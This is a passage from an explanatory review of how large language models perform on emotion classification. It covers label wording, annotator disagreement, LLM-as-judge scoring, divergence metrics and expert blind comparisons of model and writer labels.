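ChatGPT's answer was therefore acceptable in 73% of these cases and the dataset's in 61%. Most of the answers scored as errors were defensible readings, at least to two specialists. The check covers only disagreements, so it does not give ChatGPT's true accuracy, and accepting more than one reading of a text raises both figures. The experts also noticed that, across the datasets they examined, ChatGPT consistently read texts more negatively than the original annotators did and found emotions in many comments that people had marked neutral.

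Wang and colleagues did something similar for tasks in which the model had to extract both the opinion and the thing being judged. For the laptop review "Runs real quick", the gold answer marked "runs" as positive, while ChatGPT marked "speed" as positive. When people accepted such answers, ChatGPT's F1 on laptop reviews rose from 0.49 to 0.73, above the best specialised system's 0.70. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair to the other systems, whose answers were not rescored. Strict scoring understates what ChatGPT could do on these tasks, but the size of the gap depends on who does the rescoring.

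### The wording of the labels

A model's score depends on the names of the emotions it must choose from, as well as their number. In *Bias in Emotion Recognition with ChatGPT*, Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on four dialogue datasets, asking it to label each line given the lines before it. Two of the datasets, MELD and EmoryNLP, use lines from *Friends* and have seven labels each. MELD's labels are neutral, sadness, anger, disgust, fear, joy and surprise. EmoryNLP's are neutral, sad, mad, scared, powerful, peaceful and joyful. With zero-shot instructions, the model's macro-F1 was 0.43 on MELD and 0.29 on EmoryNLP.

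Two labels account for most of the difference. On EmoryNLP, the F1 was 0.51 for "joyful" but 0.03 for "peaceful" and zero for "powerful". Without those two, the average would be 0.41, about the same as on MELD. Wake and colleagues suspect that the model associates such words with emotion less readily than the standard labels. When they asked ChatGPT for common emotion labels, it listed Ekman's and Plutchik's. The dataset may also be part of the problem, since people who relabeled EmoryNLP for Ben Khalifa and colleagues agreed only slightly better than chance.

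Even changing the form of a label affected the score. Wake and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a mixture of the four datasets and tested it on IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, where its F1 for the label "happy" was 0.22. When they replaced "happy" with "happiness" in the list and changed nothing else, the same model scored 0.43, while its results for the other emotions barely got worse. They interpret this as sensitivity to the label's wording. The training data may also have contributed, because the mixture included DailyDialog, where the label is "happiness" and the fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

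GPT-3.5 was also inconsistent. When Wake and colleagues ran it twice on the MELD test texts, the two sets of answers had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.65. Variation this large makes close agreement with any other set of labels unlikely.

Shortening the list of emotions helps, but in more recent work it did not close the gap with fine-tuned models. *Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models* (2025) reports that merging fine-grained emotions into groups raised the F-scores of general-purpose models by ten points, but they still scored far below a fine-tuned RoBERTa, at about 90%. Merging also removes the distinctions needed to support a claim that models understand the finer points of emotion.

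### The position in 2026

The most careful recent comparison, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and other systems on ten social media datasets in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, with every label set reduced to joy, sadness, anger and fear. GPT-6 Luna received only instructions. The main model it was compared with was a small multilingual emotion model, fine-tuned separately on each dataset and then tested on that dataset and the other nine.

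| Dataset | Training texts | GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | Small model fine-tuned on this dataset | Small model fine-tuned on another dataset (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER, German | 1,388 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EmoEvent, English | 1,995 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| SemEval-2018, Spanish | 2,368 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| MultiEmotions-It, Italian | 1,305 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| EMit, Italian | 1,432 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
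| Universal Joy, German | 3,532 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| SemEval-2018, English | 4,257 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| EmoEvent, Spanish | 2,569 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Universal Joy, French | 3,800 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GoEmotions, English | 24,802 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Mean macro-F1 | | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

On average, GPT-6 Luna scored one point (0.01 of macro-F1) below a model trained on the same dataset. In 2023, ChatGPT's average shortfall on emotional tasks was 32 points, though over harder label sets. Piccolo and colleagues do not call the two models equal, because their data could not rule out a true gap of about four points. GPT-6 Luna was 14 points ahead on BRIGHTER and 22 points behind on GoEmotions, and these differences partly cancel out in the average. On the other eight datasets, the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

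The GoEmotions result seems to come mostly from a labelling convention. To get four labels, Piccolo and colleagues used the dataset's official grouping, which puts many positive emotions under "joy". A comment that raters marked as approval may therefore count as joy even when the writer is approving of an angry remark. The errors fit this explanation. Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability for each listed label and scored about the same as GPT-6 Luna overall, labelled 475 of the 2,034 "joy" comments as anger or sadness, compared with 166 for the model fine-tuned on GoEmotions. A system can learn the grouping from 24,802 labelled comments, but not from the word "joy" alone. Piccolo and colleagues regard this explanation as consistent with their data but not proven, since GoEmotions also had by far the most training texts, which may have helped.

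The last column of the table matters most for claims of understanding. The small model scored 0.72 on the datasets it had trained on and 0.55 on the others, a loss of 16 points before rounding, so some of its skill was specific to individual datasets. GPT-6 Luna, which had no such training, scored 15 points higher than the small model on the datasets that were new to it. Queloz and Beckmann treat understanding as a sign that competence will survive a change of conditions. On that view, GPT-6 Luna has the better claim to understanding, even though the small model was narrowly ahead on familiar data. A publicly downloadable emotion model, trained on real posts in 19 languages, came closer but still trailed GPT-6 Luna by about six points on the eight datasets where the comparison was fair.

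Newer models also depend less on the wording of their instructions. Piccolo and colleagues gave each system four versions of the question, with the emotions in a different order each time. GPT-6 Luna's score typically varied by 1.3 points between versions, and putting the instructions in the language of the texts instead of Italian made no measurable difference. Small models are still more sensitive to such changes. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B varied by 7.3 points and chose the first emotion listed about a third of the time.

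Long label sets remain difficult. Using all 28 GoEmotions labels, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that a fine-tuned RoBERTa matched the spread of human answers much more closely than GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. *EmoS* (2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 with a fine-tuned Qwen 3 on the same dataset. Gemini 3 missed many cases of the rare emotions, while the fine-tuned model found more of them but raised more false alarms.

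Extra training also helps models rate how strongly a text expresses an emotion. In *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026), fine-tuning Mistral models raised agreement with human ratings from 58.0 to 80.5 for fear and from 41.6 to 62.3 for surprise, where 100 is perfect agreement. The smaller of the two fine-tuned models beat every zero-shot model in the comparison.

Most of these tests used the cheaper, faster models in each family. Piccolo and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, at roughly two cents per thousand texts. *Emo-Jev* (2026), however, asked GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three other models for intermediate analysis as well as for a label alone, on eight datasets covering sentiment, emotion, sarcasm and humour. Piccolo and colleagues report that the best of the five averaged a macro-F1 of 0.673, but note that this figure rests on single runs. Flagship models might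 do better on GoEmotions, but if the remaining gap comes from labelling conventions, they will close it only if someone tells them those conventions. Piccolo and colleagues also tested only five European languages, all with plenty of text online, so their averages are no guide to languages with much less training data.

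## What if the people who label a text disagree about its emotion?

Most of the scores so far come from comparing a model's answer with a single gold label, which can hide real disagreement among the people who labelled the text. In one episode of *Friends*, Rachel says, "You know? Forget it!" Three graduate students who watched the clip labelled it sadness, disgust and anger, respectively. If a test accepts only one of these labels, a model that gives either of the others is marked wrong.

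Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2018) built the *MELD* dataset by relabelling an older one. Five crowdworkers had labelled the older version from transcripts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34. For 2,772 lines, they agreed that the speaker felt an emotion but not on which one. Poria and colleagues showed their annotators the video as well, and kappa rose to 0.43, so some of the earlier disagreement had come from missing information. For example, "Great, now he is waving back" looks like joy in the transcript, but the annotators labelled it disgust because of the speaker's flat voice and frown. Even with the video, agreement was only moderate.

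EmoryNLP, the other dataset based on *Friends*, has much lower agreement. In *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zahiri and Choi (2017) paid four crowdworkers per line to choose among seven labels and measured a kappa of about 0.14. An earlier round with 37 labels had a kappa of 0.008, which is practically chance. On about a quarter of the lines, the four workers split two against two or all chose differently, so Zahiri and Choi took one worker's choice as the correct emotion, picking the worker who usually sided with the majority.

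### Why readers differ

Researchers call such differences human label variation, a term from Barbara Plank, who argued in 2022 that they should not automatically count as errors. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) separates several causes of disagreement by looking at who chose which labels. In its main case, three readers labelled Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, giving each passage up to three of Plutchik's eight emotions. The readers were all women in their mid-twenties from the same research group and native English speakers. Even so, the two who labelled most of the book chose the same first emotion for only 42% of passages and shared at least one emotion on 62%.

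Some passages support two readings. When one reader chose fear for a passage, the other was about 1.5 times as likely as usual to choose anticipation. But each reader gave both labels to the same passage less often than chance would predict, one by 12% and the other by 20%. They seem to have treated fear and anticipation more as competing interpretations of a coming danger than as feelings present together.

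Other differences come from labelling habits. One GoEmotions annotator gave almost two more labels per comment than others who had read the same comments. Missing answers can also look like disagreement. The third reader of the Hemingway book labelled only 184 of its 1,677 passages. Her macro-F1 agreement with the others was about 0.08 over the whole book but nearly 0.4 on the passages she had labelled.

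Counting votes cannot separate these causes. Öhman and colleagues give three cases that produce the same totals:

| Case | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Votes for fear | Votes for anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two emotions at once | fear and anticipation | fear | no emotion | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Competing readings | fear | fear | anticipation | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| A missing answer, counted as "no" | fear and anticipation | fear | blank | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

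A majority vote gives all three cases the label "fear." A model that answers "anticipation" is marked wrong each time, although at least one reader chose the same label.

The standard GoEmotions test leaves out the comments that people disagreed about most. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) deleted every label that only one annotator had chosen, then dropped the 7% of comments with no label left, so the published scores for the dataset don't cover those comments.

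### Do models fail where people disagree?

In September 2026, Ben Khalifa and colleagues examined whether models' errors on dialogue come from the models or from labels like these. They gave four downloadable models (LLaMA-70B, Qwen-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-7B) each line along with everything said before it, and asked them to choose one emotion for the line without showing them any examples.

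| Dataset | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 | F1 for neutral | F1 for a weak label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 0.53–0.63 | 0.42–0.52 | 0.70–0.72 | fear, 0.25–0.33 |
| EmoryNLP | 0.32–0.39 | 0.27–0.35 | 0.49–0.53 | peaceful, 0.03–0.11 |
| DailyDialog | 0.63–0.77 | 0.32–0.41 | 0.69–0.83 | fear, 0.12–0.16 |

Some published macro-F1 scores are lower than those in the table because they divide the same total by eight or ten instead of seven. This is probably because the models sometimes gave answers outside the list and the scoring program counted these as extra categories. Wording may also explain why Qwen-32B scored zero for joy on MELD, since it scored 0.56 for happiness on DailyDialog.

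Ben Khalifa and colleagues read 300 of the misclassified lines to find out what they had in common. They then wrote simple rules to tag every test line that contained a negation such as "don't", an exclamation mark, an interjection such as "ugh", or a question mark, or that had fewer than five words. On DailyDialog, each model misclassified roughly 45–50% of the lines with negations or exclamation marks. Error rates were lower for interjections and questions, and lowest for short lines.

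This comparison does not hold the emotion constant. Most DailyDialog lines are neutral, and models do best on neutral lines. Exclamation marks presumably appear more often in emotional lines, so they may partly indicate that a line has a rarer label.

All four models failed on the same kinds of line, which led Ben Khalifa and colleagues to suspect the labels. They drew 200 utterances from each of the three datasets and from IEMOCAP, the acted conversations, and had four people choose one label for each. They counted the original label as a fifth annotator and averaged Cohen's kappa over all pairs. Kappa was 0.43 for MELD, 0.29 for DailyDialog, 0.27 for IEMOCAP and 0.14 for EmoryNLP. Agreement was strong in only 35% of cases, mostly neutral lines. For fear, disgust and sadness, usually three or fewer of the five labels matched.

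The models' macro-F1 scores follow the same order as human agreement, with MELD highest and EmoryNLP lowest. That fits the idea that disagreement over labels lowers scores, but there are only three datasets. The kappas for MELD and EmoryNLP also match, to two decimal places, those the datasets' creators published. New annotators labeling a new sample would be unlikely to reproduce both figures, so it is safer not to count them as new evidence. The sample also had to include every emotion, so it may contain a larger share of rare, difficult cases than the full datasets do.

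Ben Khalifa and colleagues also tried to predict how far people would agree on a line. They noted by hand whether the speaker's intention was clear, whether there were several intentions, whether the context settled the matter, and whether the line had an emotion word or strong punctuation. A simple classifier used these notes to predict low, medium or high agreement, with an accuracy of 0.84 on MELD and 0.58 on EmoryNLP. The test used only about 25 lines per dataset, so one line changes the score by about four points. Lines with medium agreement usually had unclear or multiple intentions, but lines on which all five labels differed usually had a single, clear intention, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ambiguity causes disagreement.

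They then relaxed the scoring, counting a model's answer as correct if it matched at least one of the five labels. Eight models scored between 0.70 and 0.97. This is a large improvement, but the rule is very generous. If five people give a line four different labels out of seven, a random guess has a 57% chance of being counted as correct. The rule is therefore most lenient where people disagree most, and EmoryNLP scores rose to 0.74–0.93, about the same as MELD's 0.79–0.93. Ben Khalifa and colleagues do not report how often one person's label matches at least one of the other four, which would be a useful comparison. Even under this rule, the models still missed fear and disgust, mostly by choosing more common emotions.

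### A model as the judge

A more flexible remedy is to ask about each emotion separately. Ben Khalifa and colleagues gave a second model, the judge, a line and its context and asked, one emotion at a time, whether each emotion on a list was plausible. A line could therefore have several acceptable answers. To check the judge's answers, they counted an emotion as plausible if it was among the five labels.

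Six judges reached kappas between 0.32 and 0.67 against this standard. The best kappa was 0.67 on DailyDialog, 0.56 on MELD, 0.53 on EmoryNLP and 0.49 on IEMOCAP. These figures look better than the agreement between people, but they come from an easier task, because a yes-or-no question about a pooled set of answers leaves less room for disagreement than a choice among seven emotions.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues also say that the judges rarely accepted emotions that no person had chosen, but their figures do not establish this. For every judge, the "false positive rate" they give equals one minus its accuracy, so it appears to be the overall error rate, which also counts plausible emotions that the judge rejected.

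The method can also become circular, because the judges come from the same model families as the models they would assess, and LLaMA-70B appears in both roles. For example, a model that reads only the transcript of "Great, now he is waving back" may answer "joy", and a judge reading the same transcript may well accept joy as plausible. The answer then counts as correct although the speaker is disgusted. The overall figures would hardly reveal mistakes that the judge and the tested model share. To find them, researchers would have to collect the answers that the judge accepted but no person had chosen, and have new people read them. For now, the judge's approval is better evidence that an answer is defensible when the judge makes different errors from the model it assesses.

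### Comparing the spread of answers

Inoshita and colleagues took another approach in April 2026. They kept every human label, treated the labels for each text as a distribution, and measured how far the model's distribution was from it. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For distributions *p* and *q* with average *m* = (*p* + *q*) / 2, it is

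JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ *D*(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ *D*(*q* ‖ *m*), where *D*(*p* ‖ *m*) = Σ *p* log₂(*p* / *m*)

If half the people label a sarcastic comment as amusement and half as annoyance, while a model labels it as amusement every time, then *p* is (0.5, 0.5), *q* is (1, 0) and *m* is (0.75, 0.25).

- For the people, *D* = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.208.
- For the model, *D* = log₂(1 / 0.75) = 0.415.
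- The divergence is half the sum, 0.31.

A majority-vote test might give this model full marks or none, depending on how somebody broke the tie.

Inoshita and colleagues used 2,000 GoEmotions comments and 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, whose annotators rated valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 5. They ran each of four zero-shot models 40 times on every text, ten times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. They collected 640,000 responses in total. For comparison, they used a small RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GoEmotions, whose probabilities for the 28 labels already form a distribution.

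They also measured uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 if everybody gives the same label and 1 if answers split evenly between two labels. If models are uncertain about the same texts as people, the models' entropy should rise and fall with people's. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both rank the texts in the same order.

| Model | Mean divergence from people on GoEmotions | Correlation between human and model uncertainty |
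|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

On average, the zero-shot models' answers were further from people's labels than those of the model in the example that always answered "amusement". The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to human uncertainty.

Even a high correlation between a model's uncertainty and that of human labellers would not show that the model captures how people label a text. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of a text that 20% of people label positive when a model predicts 80%. The two distributions are equally spread out, so the uncertainty matches perfectly, but they favour opposite answers.

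Divergence can also mislead. Qwen3-8B has the best figure among the zero-shot models partly because it chose neutral 16 percentage points more often than people did. On EmoBank, it similarly kept its ratings close to the middle of the scale and had the smallest average error. GPT-5.4-mini had a larger average error there, but its ratings rose and fell more closely with human ratings.

The other three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, leaned the opposite way, choosing disapproval 18, 16 and 27 points more often than people did. Kocoń and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that ChatGPT read texts more negatively than the original annotators. When Inoshita and colleagues used part of the human data to adjust each model's label rates to resemble human ones, divergence fell by about 12–14% for these three models. Part of the gap is thus a consistent tendency that users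 can correct without improving the model's reading, but most of the gap remained after the adjustment.

The fine-tuned model's advantage is harder to interpret. Inoshita and colleagues describe sampling their comments from the full GoEmotions collection and do not mention removing those in RoBERTa's training set, so RoBERTa may have already seen many of the test comments and their labels. The researchers conclude that closing the gap takes training on the dataset rather than a larger model. But they tested only small or inexpensive zero-shot models, so the experiment does not show how the largest models of 2026 would perform.

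### How good a picture of human opinion is this?

GoEmotions has three to five annotators per comment. If three people each give one label, the share for any emotion can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one, and this coarseness alone produces divergence. Suppose the public is evenly split between amusement and annoyance, and a model predicts exactly that split. Three random readers will all choose the same emotion a quarter of the time, giving the model a divergence of 0.31. The rest of the time they will split two to one, giving a divergence of 0.02. The model's average divergence would be about 0.09, even though its prediction is correct. With more than two plausible emotions, the average would be higher.

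Forty answers from one model also vary for different reasons than forty people's answers do. People disagree because they have different experiences, draw the line between emotions in different places, or understand the instructions differently. Sampling repeats one model's prediction with some randomness, and the spread of the answers depends on the temperature. Qwen3-8B's divergence was 0.55 at the lowest temperature and 0.45 at the highest, though the model itself was the same. Inoshita and colleagues state that they use sampling to estimate the model's own distribution, not to simulate human disagreement. For this reason they report each temperature separately, and the divergence of all four zero-shot models stayed above 0.45 at every setting.

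Differences in instructions can also increase the divergence. The models had to select all the emotions that applied, whereas the GoEmotions annotators were told to choose only those they were reasonably confident about, and 83% of comments ended up with one label. If every annotator labels a comment "anger" and a model always answers "anger, annoyance", the model's shares are one half each and the divergence is again 0.31, though few readers would say the model had misunderstood the comment.

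### Emotions with telltale words

The models came much closer to people on some emotions than on others. For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues measured how the share of people choosing it correlated, across texts, with the share of model answers choosing it. The correlations for the four zero-shot models were 0.63–0.76 for gratitude and 0.51–0.66 for love, but only 0.10–0.15 for approval and 0.06–0.18 for realization. People usually express gratitude with words such as "thanks". Realization has fewer fixed phrases, and a reader often has to infer what the writer has just grasped.

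To test this explanation, they scored each emotion on how plainly its texts express it. Half of the score measured how close the emotion's name was in meaning to the texts labelled with it, and the other half measured how many of those texts contained a word from a published list for that emotion. Across the 28 labels, the combined score had a correlation of 0.51 with human–model agreement. The word list alone had a correlation of 0.28, which was not statistically significant. This supports a link between plain expression and agreement, but not the narrower claim that models merely spot listed words. Testing whether models use such words as a shortcut would require altered texts.

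People and models find the same emotions easy to label. Demszky and colleagues found that annotators agreed most on gratitude, admiration and amusement, and that agreement tended to be highest for emotions with strong markers, such as "thanks" and "lol". A BERT model they fine-tuned in 2020 scored an F1 of 0.86 for gratitude and 0.21 for realization. They suggest that some emotions need more context than a single comment supplies, and their annotators saw each comment without the surrounding discussion. When annotators agree less on an emotion, as they seem to for realization, a low score is weaker evidence against the model than it would be for gratitude.

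### Models agree with each other more than with people

Ben Khalifa and colleagues, who studied dialogue, took the models' shared errors as a sign of faulty labels, but the models could also share errors because they learned from similar text. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on 1,350 passages from old books. Three models (LLaMA 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B) and three crowdworkers judged whether a given emotion was each passage's dominant tone.

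| Comparison | All passages | Sarcasm only |
|---|---|---|
| All three models gave the same answer | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| All three people gave the same answer | 62.6% | 24.7% |
| The models' majority matched the people's majority | 58.1% | 57.3% |

The models' majority answer matched the people's on 58% of passages, and the three people were unanimous on 63%. Reichman and colleagues compare these figures and conclude that the models are within the range of human variation, but the figures measure different things. If three people answering yes or no are unanimous 63% of the time, two of them picked at random agree on about 75% of passages, because two of the three must agree even when the third dissents. The models' 58% is closer to the 50% expected from coin tosses. The match rose to 66% when all three models agreed, so their unanimity was only slightly informative.

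The 85% figure overstates how often the models agree, because Reichman and colleagues deliberately drew half the passages from those that all three models had accepted. If the models gave the same answers again, they were unanimous on about 70% of the other half, which is still a higher rate than the people reached.

Agreement also varies with the emotion. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), models again agreed with each other more than human annotators did. The models agreed most on joy, love and annoyance, while people agreed most on grief, sadness and fear. Both groups agreed less on approval, relief and realization.

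### Is the model wrong, or the gold label?

The studies of dialogue make a good case against relying on one gold label. When people are split over a line, a model that gives the minority's label has not clearly misread it. When Kocoń and colleagues checked cases where ChatGPT's label differed from the dataset's, specialists accepted ChatGPT's more often. Whether a model matches the label on a contested text is weak evidence of whether it understood the text.

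Annotators can also disagree because the codebook is vague. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used 13 models to repeat yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers also labelled the texts themselves, without discussing difficult cases. On the seven tasks where they agreed best, their Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an alpha of 0.47–0.64 with them. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and those models had an alpha of 0.29–0.44 with them. The models also agreed less with one another on the texts that divided the researchers.

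When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote an unclear codebook with sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases, their agreement with each other rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models improved to between 0.54 and 0.64, while two small ones got worse. The readers and texts stayed the same, so much of the original disagreement must have come from the instructions. When identifying "emotive rhetoric", the researchers agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, so a model that does as well as they did on that task has only matched people who were, in effect, applying different definitions.

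Ambiguity does not explain every error. In the study by Inoshita and colleagues, the zero-shot models still had divergences between 0.31 and 0.56 on the GoEmotions comments that all annotators labelled alike, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Extra labels and RoBERTa's possible familiarity with the comments may account for some of this gap, but disagreement among the annotators can't. In the dialogue study, the models still replaced fear and disgust with more common emotions when Ben Khalifa and colleagues accepted any label that a person had chosen.

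Researchers can better distinguish these explanations by scoring agreed and contested texts separately. Nakamura and colleagues did so by comparing each model with one researcher at a time. On the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched that researcher on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed, and on 66% when they did not. The 89% is more useful for judging a model because those texts have a reasonably clear answer.

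Finding the texts that people disagree about still takes several human readers. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people review the texts on which models disagree, which worked on their political material. It would have failed on the sarcastic passages that Reichman and colleagues tested. All three models gave the same answer on 94% of those passages, so almost none would have gone to a human reader, but human readers were unanimous on only a quarter.

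## Whose label counts: the writer's, the reader's or the expert's?

Outside readers often disagree about the emotion in a text, so researchers can ask the writer instead. Shu and colleagues came close to this with EXPRESS, a set of Reddit posts in which models had to fill in the emotion word the writer had used. They also showed three emotion experts the model's word and the writer's, without saying which was which. The experts chose the model's word slightly more often, so it is unclear which word should count as correct.

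### Guessing the writer's own word

Shu and colleagues began with a published list of 271 emotion words and searched Reddit for posts that contained any of them. A program hid the words that described the writer's own feelings but not other people's, so it hid "angry" in "I have felt extremely angry" but left "I feel he was sad" unchanged. The researchers then reviewed the posts by hand to remove mistakes. The finished set covers 251 of the emotion words, and its posts average 259 words, compared with 13 for GoEmotions comments.

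The strictest score gives credit only for the writer's exact word. Because different words can name much the same feeling, Shu and colleagues also compared the words' emotional profiles in EmoLex. In this dictionary, crowdworkers marked whether each word goes with each of Plutchik's eight basic emotions, and with positive or negative sentiment. Each profile has ten yes-or-no entries, and two words match only if all ten are the same. A third score, an F1 over the ten entries, gives partial credit. For example, if the writer's word goes with fear and negative sentiment, and the model's word goes with fear, sadness and negative sentiment, the profiles do not match, but the model gets an F1 of 0.80.

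| Model and instruction | Exact word | Full profile | Partial credit (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 31% | 39% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, four random examples | 35% | 42% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, four similar posts as examples | 36% | 44% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 31% | 38% | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa | 32% | 37% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 26% | 34% | 0.68 |

Shu and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in May 2026, but the newest models they tested date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. A program that always answered "happy", the most common word, would be right about 6% of the time. GPT-4o scored well above that, and examples helped it slightly. Step-by-step reasoning helped none of the seven chat-style models and made most of them worse. Google's Gemma 2 27B fell from 27% to 15% on exact words, partly because the Gemma models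 often stopped answering in the required format.

RoBERTa, with about 125 million parameters, is much smaller than the chat models, yet it found the exact word as often as GPT-4o did. Its developers trained it to fill in hidden words, which is the whole task in this test. Part of the skill is knowing which words people usually write in a given spot, and a model can learn that without understanding much about the writer's situation. GPT-4o earned more partial credit, which suggests that its wrong answers were closer to the writer's meaning.

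It is hard to say how good 31% is, because Shu and colleagues did not have people fill the same blanks and there is no human score to compare it with. The profile score is also stricter than it looks, because EmoLex gives near-synonyms different profiles. A model that answers "grateful" where the writer put "thankful" is marked wrong on both measures, and this was one of the most common mistakes. In another post, a writer worries that a change in the law will end their medical treatment. The hidden word was "fear", and GPT-4o answered "anxiety". The rest of the post contains both "afraid" and "anxiety", so a human reader could hardly have known which word belonged in the gap.

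Some errors do look like a real limitation. The models overused a few words, such as "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed", where people had written "restless", "annoyed" or "panicked". They also tended to choose milder words, such as "afraid" for "terrified". On 1,000 posts, GPT-4o did no better with the full text, which averaged about 1,350 words, than with a passage of about 350 words.

### Three experts and a blind choice

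For the blind test, Shu and colleagues selected 213 posts on which the writer's word and GPT-4o's had different profiles. They used GPT-4o's answers from its best setting, which gave it similar posts as examples. The three experts were two psychology doctorate holders who had done research on emotion and a counselling psychologist with clinical experience. They saw the two words in random order and could choose either one, both or neither.

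At least two of the three experts chose the model's word for 97 posts, the writer's for 89 and "both" for 5. On the remaining 22, all three gave different answers. If the experts had no preference between the model's word and the writer's, a gap of at least eight posts would still appear about 60% of the time.

The experts also agreed little with each other (Fleiss' kappa 0.21). All three made the same choice on 36% of the posts, about 77. They split two to one on roughly 114 more, so one expert changing their mind could have altered the result on over half of the posts. Overall, two experts favoured the model's words and one favoured the writers', so a different panel of three might easily have reversed the outcome.

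The experts' reasons are more informative than the totals. One expert wrote down a reason for every choice, the researchers sorted these reasons into types, and the other two experts used the same types.

| Reason for the choice | Chose the writer's word | Chose the model's word |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the other words in the post better | 101 | 58 |
| Is specific or general to the right degree | 39 | 69 |
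| Fits a published definition or theory of the emotion | 25 | 57 |
| Has the right intensity for the situation | 20 | 37 |
| Other reasons | 92 | 79 |
| Total | 277 | 300 |

The writer's word usually won because it suited the rest of the post, while the model's word more often won because it was more precise or fitted a definition. This might be expected from a program that has learned which words usually go with which situations. Its answer tends to be the typical one, and an expert who compares the situation with a textbook definition will often find that answer more fitting than a word the writer chose without consulting a definition.

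In one post, a young person describes failing at one activity after another while their parents look on in disappointment. The writer's word was "numb" and the model's was "frustrated". The expert chose "frustrated", arguing that somebody with the other feelings in the post could not be numb. But the writer uses "numb" again at the end of the same passage. The expert may be right about how psychologists use the word, but knows no more about what the writer felt than any other reader does. Experts sometimes used definitions to reject the model's label too. When a writer felt that a friend was replacing them, an expert preferred the writer's "upset" to GPT-4o's "jealous" because the post did not meet a published definition of jealousy.

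The test therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-4o names emotions better than the people who feel them. It better supports a weaker claim, that a specialist would accept many of the words counted as the model's errors. It also shows how uncertain an expert label can be at this level of detail, since three qualified people often disagreed about which of two words fitted better.

### Does a preferred label have to be accurate?

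Evaluators in earlier studies preferred a model's labels more clearly. In *From Text to Emotion* (Niu, Jaiswal and Mower Provost, 2024), four students compared GPT-4's labels with the original human ones on texts where the two had no label in common. The students preferred GPT-4's labels for 62% of the texts from ISEAR (a cross-cultural survey of emotional experiences), 68% of the tweets and 71% of the GoEmotions comments.

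In a larger follow-up, Niu and colleagues recruited 59 crowdworkers to judge 990 texts from the same three collections. GPT-4's labels received 62% of the votes, and 53 of the 59 people chose them more often than the human ones. The crowdworkers rated 30% of GPT-4's labels as totally accurate, compared with 19% of the human labels. But when three people all felt sure of the emotion in a text, they preferred the same label only 40.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. So the overall preference for GPT-4's labels is fairly solid, but it is weak evidence about which label is better for any one text.

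People can also prefer a label for reasons other than accuracy. For 55% to 74% of the texts, depending on the collection, the four students preferred GPT-4's description of the emotion in its own words to the label it had picked from the fixed list. Freer, richer wording is more appealing and may also be more accurate, but preference votes don't show whether the students chose it for its appeal or its accuracy.

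How much the vote proves depends on where the original labels came from. Crowdworkers labelled the GoEmotions comments as readers, so if new readers prefer GPT-4's label, that is reasonable evidence that the original label was a poor account of how people read the comment. The ISEAR labels come from the writers. Researchers asked people to describe a time when they felt a particular emotion, such as anger or shame, and that emotion became the label. An evaluator who prefers GPT-4's answer there is overruling the person who had the experience. GPT-4 labelled 260 accounts of anger as sadness, but only 27 accounts of sadness as anger. Some of the writers who reported anger were probably sad as well, since an event can cause both and the label set allowed only one. But the evaluators' votes show only how other people read the accounts.

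Later studies only partly support the preference for model labels. In the expert test on EXPRESS, which is the closest to a repeat with a newer model, the model did about as well as the writers.

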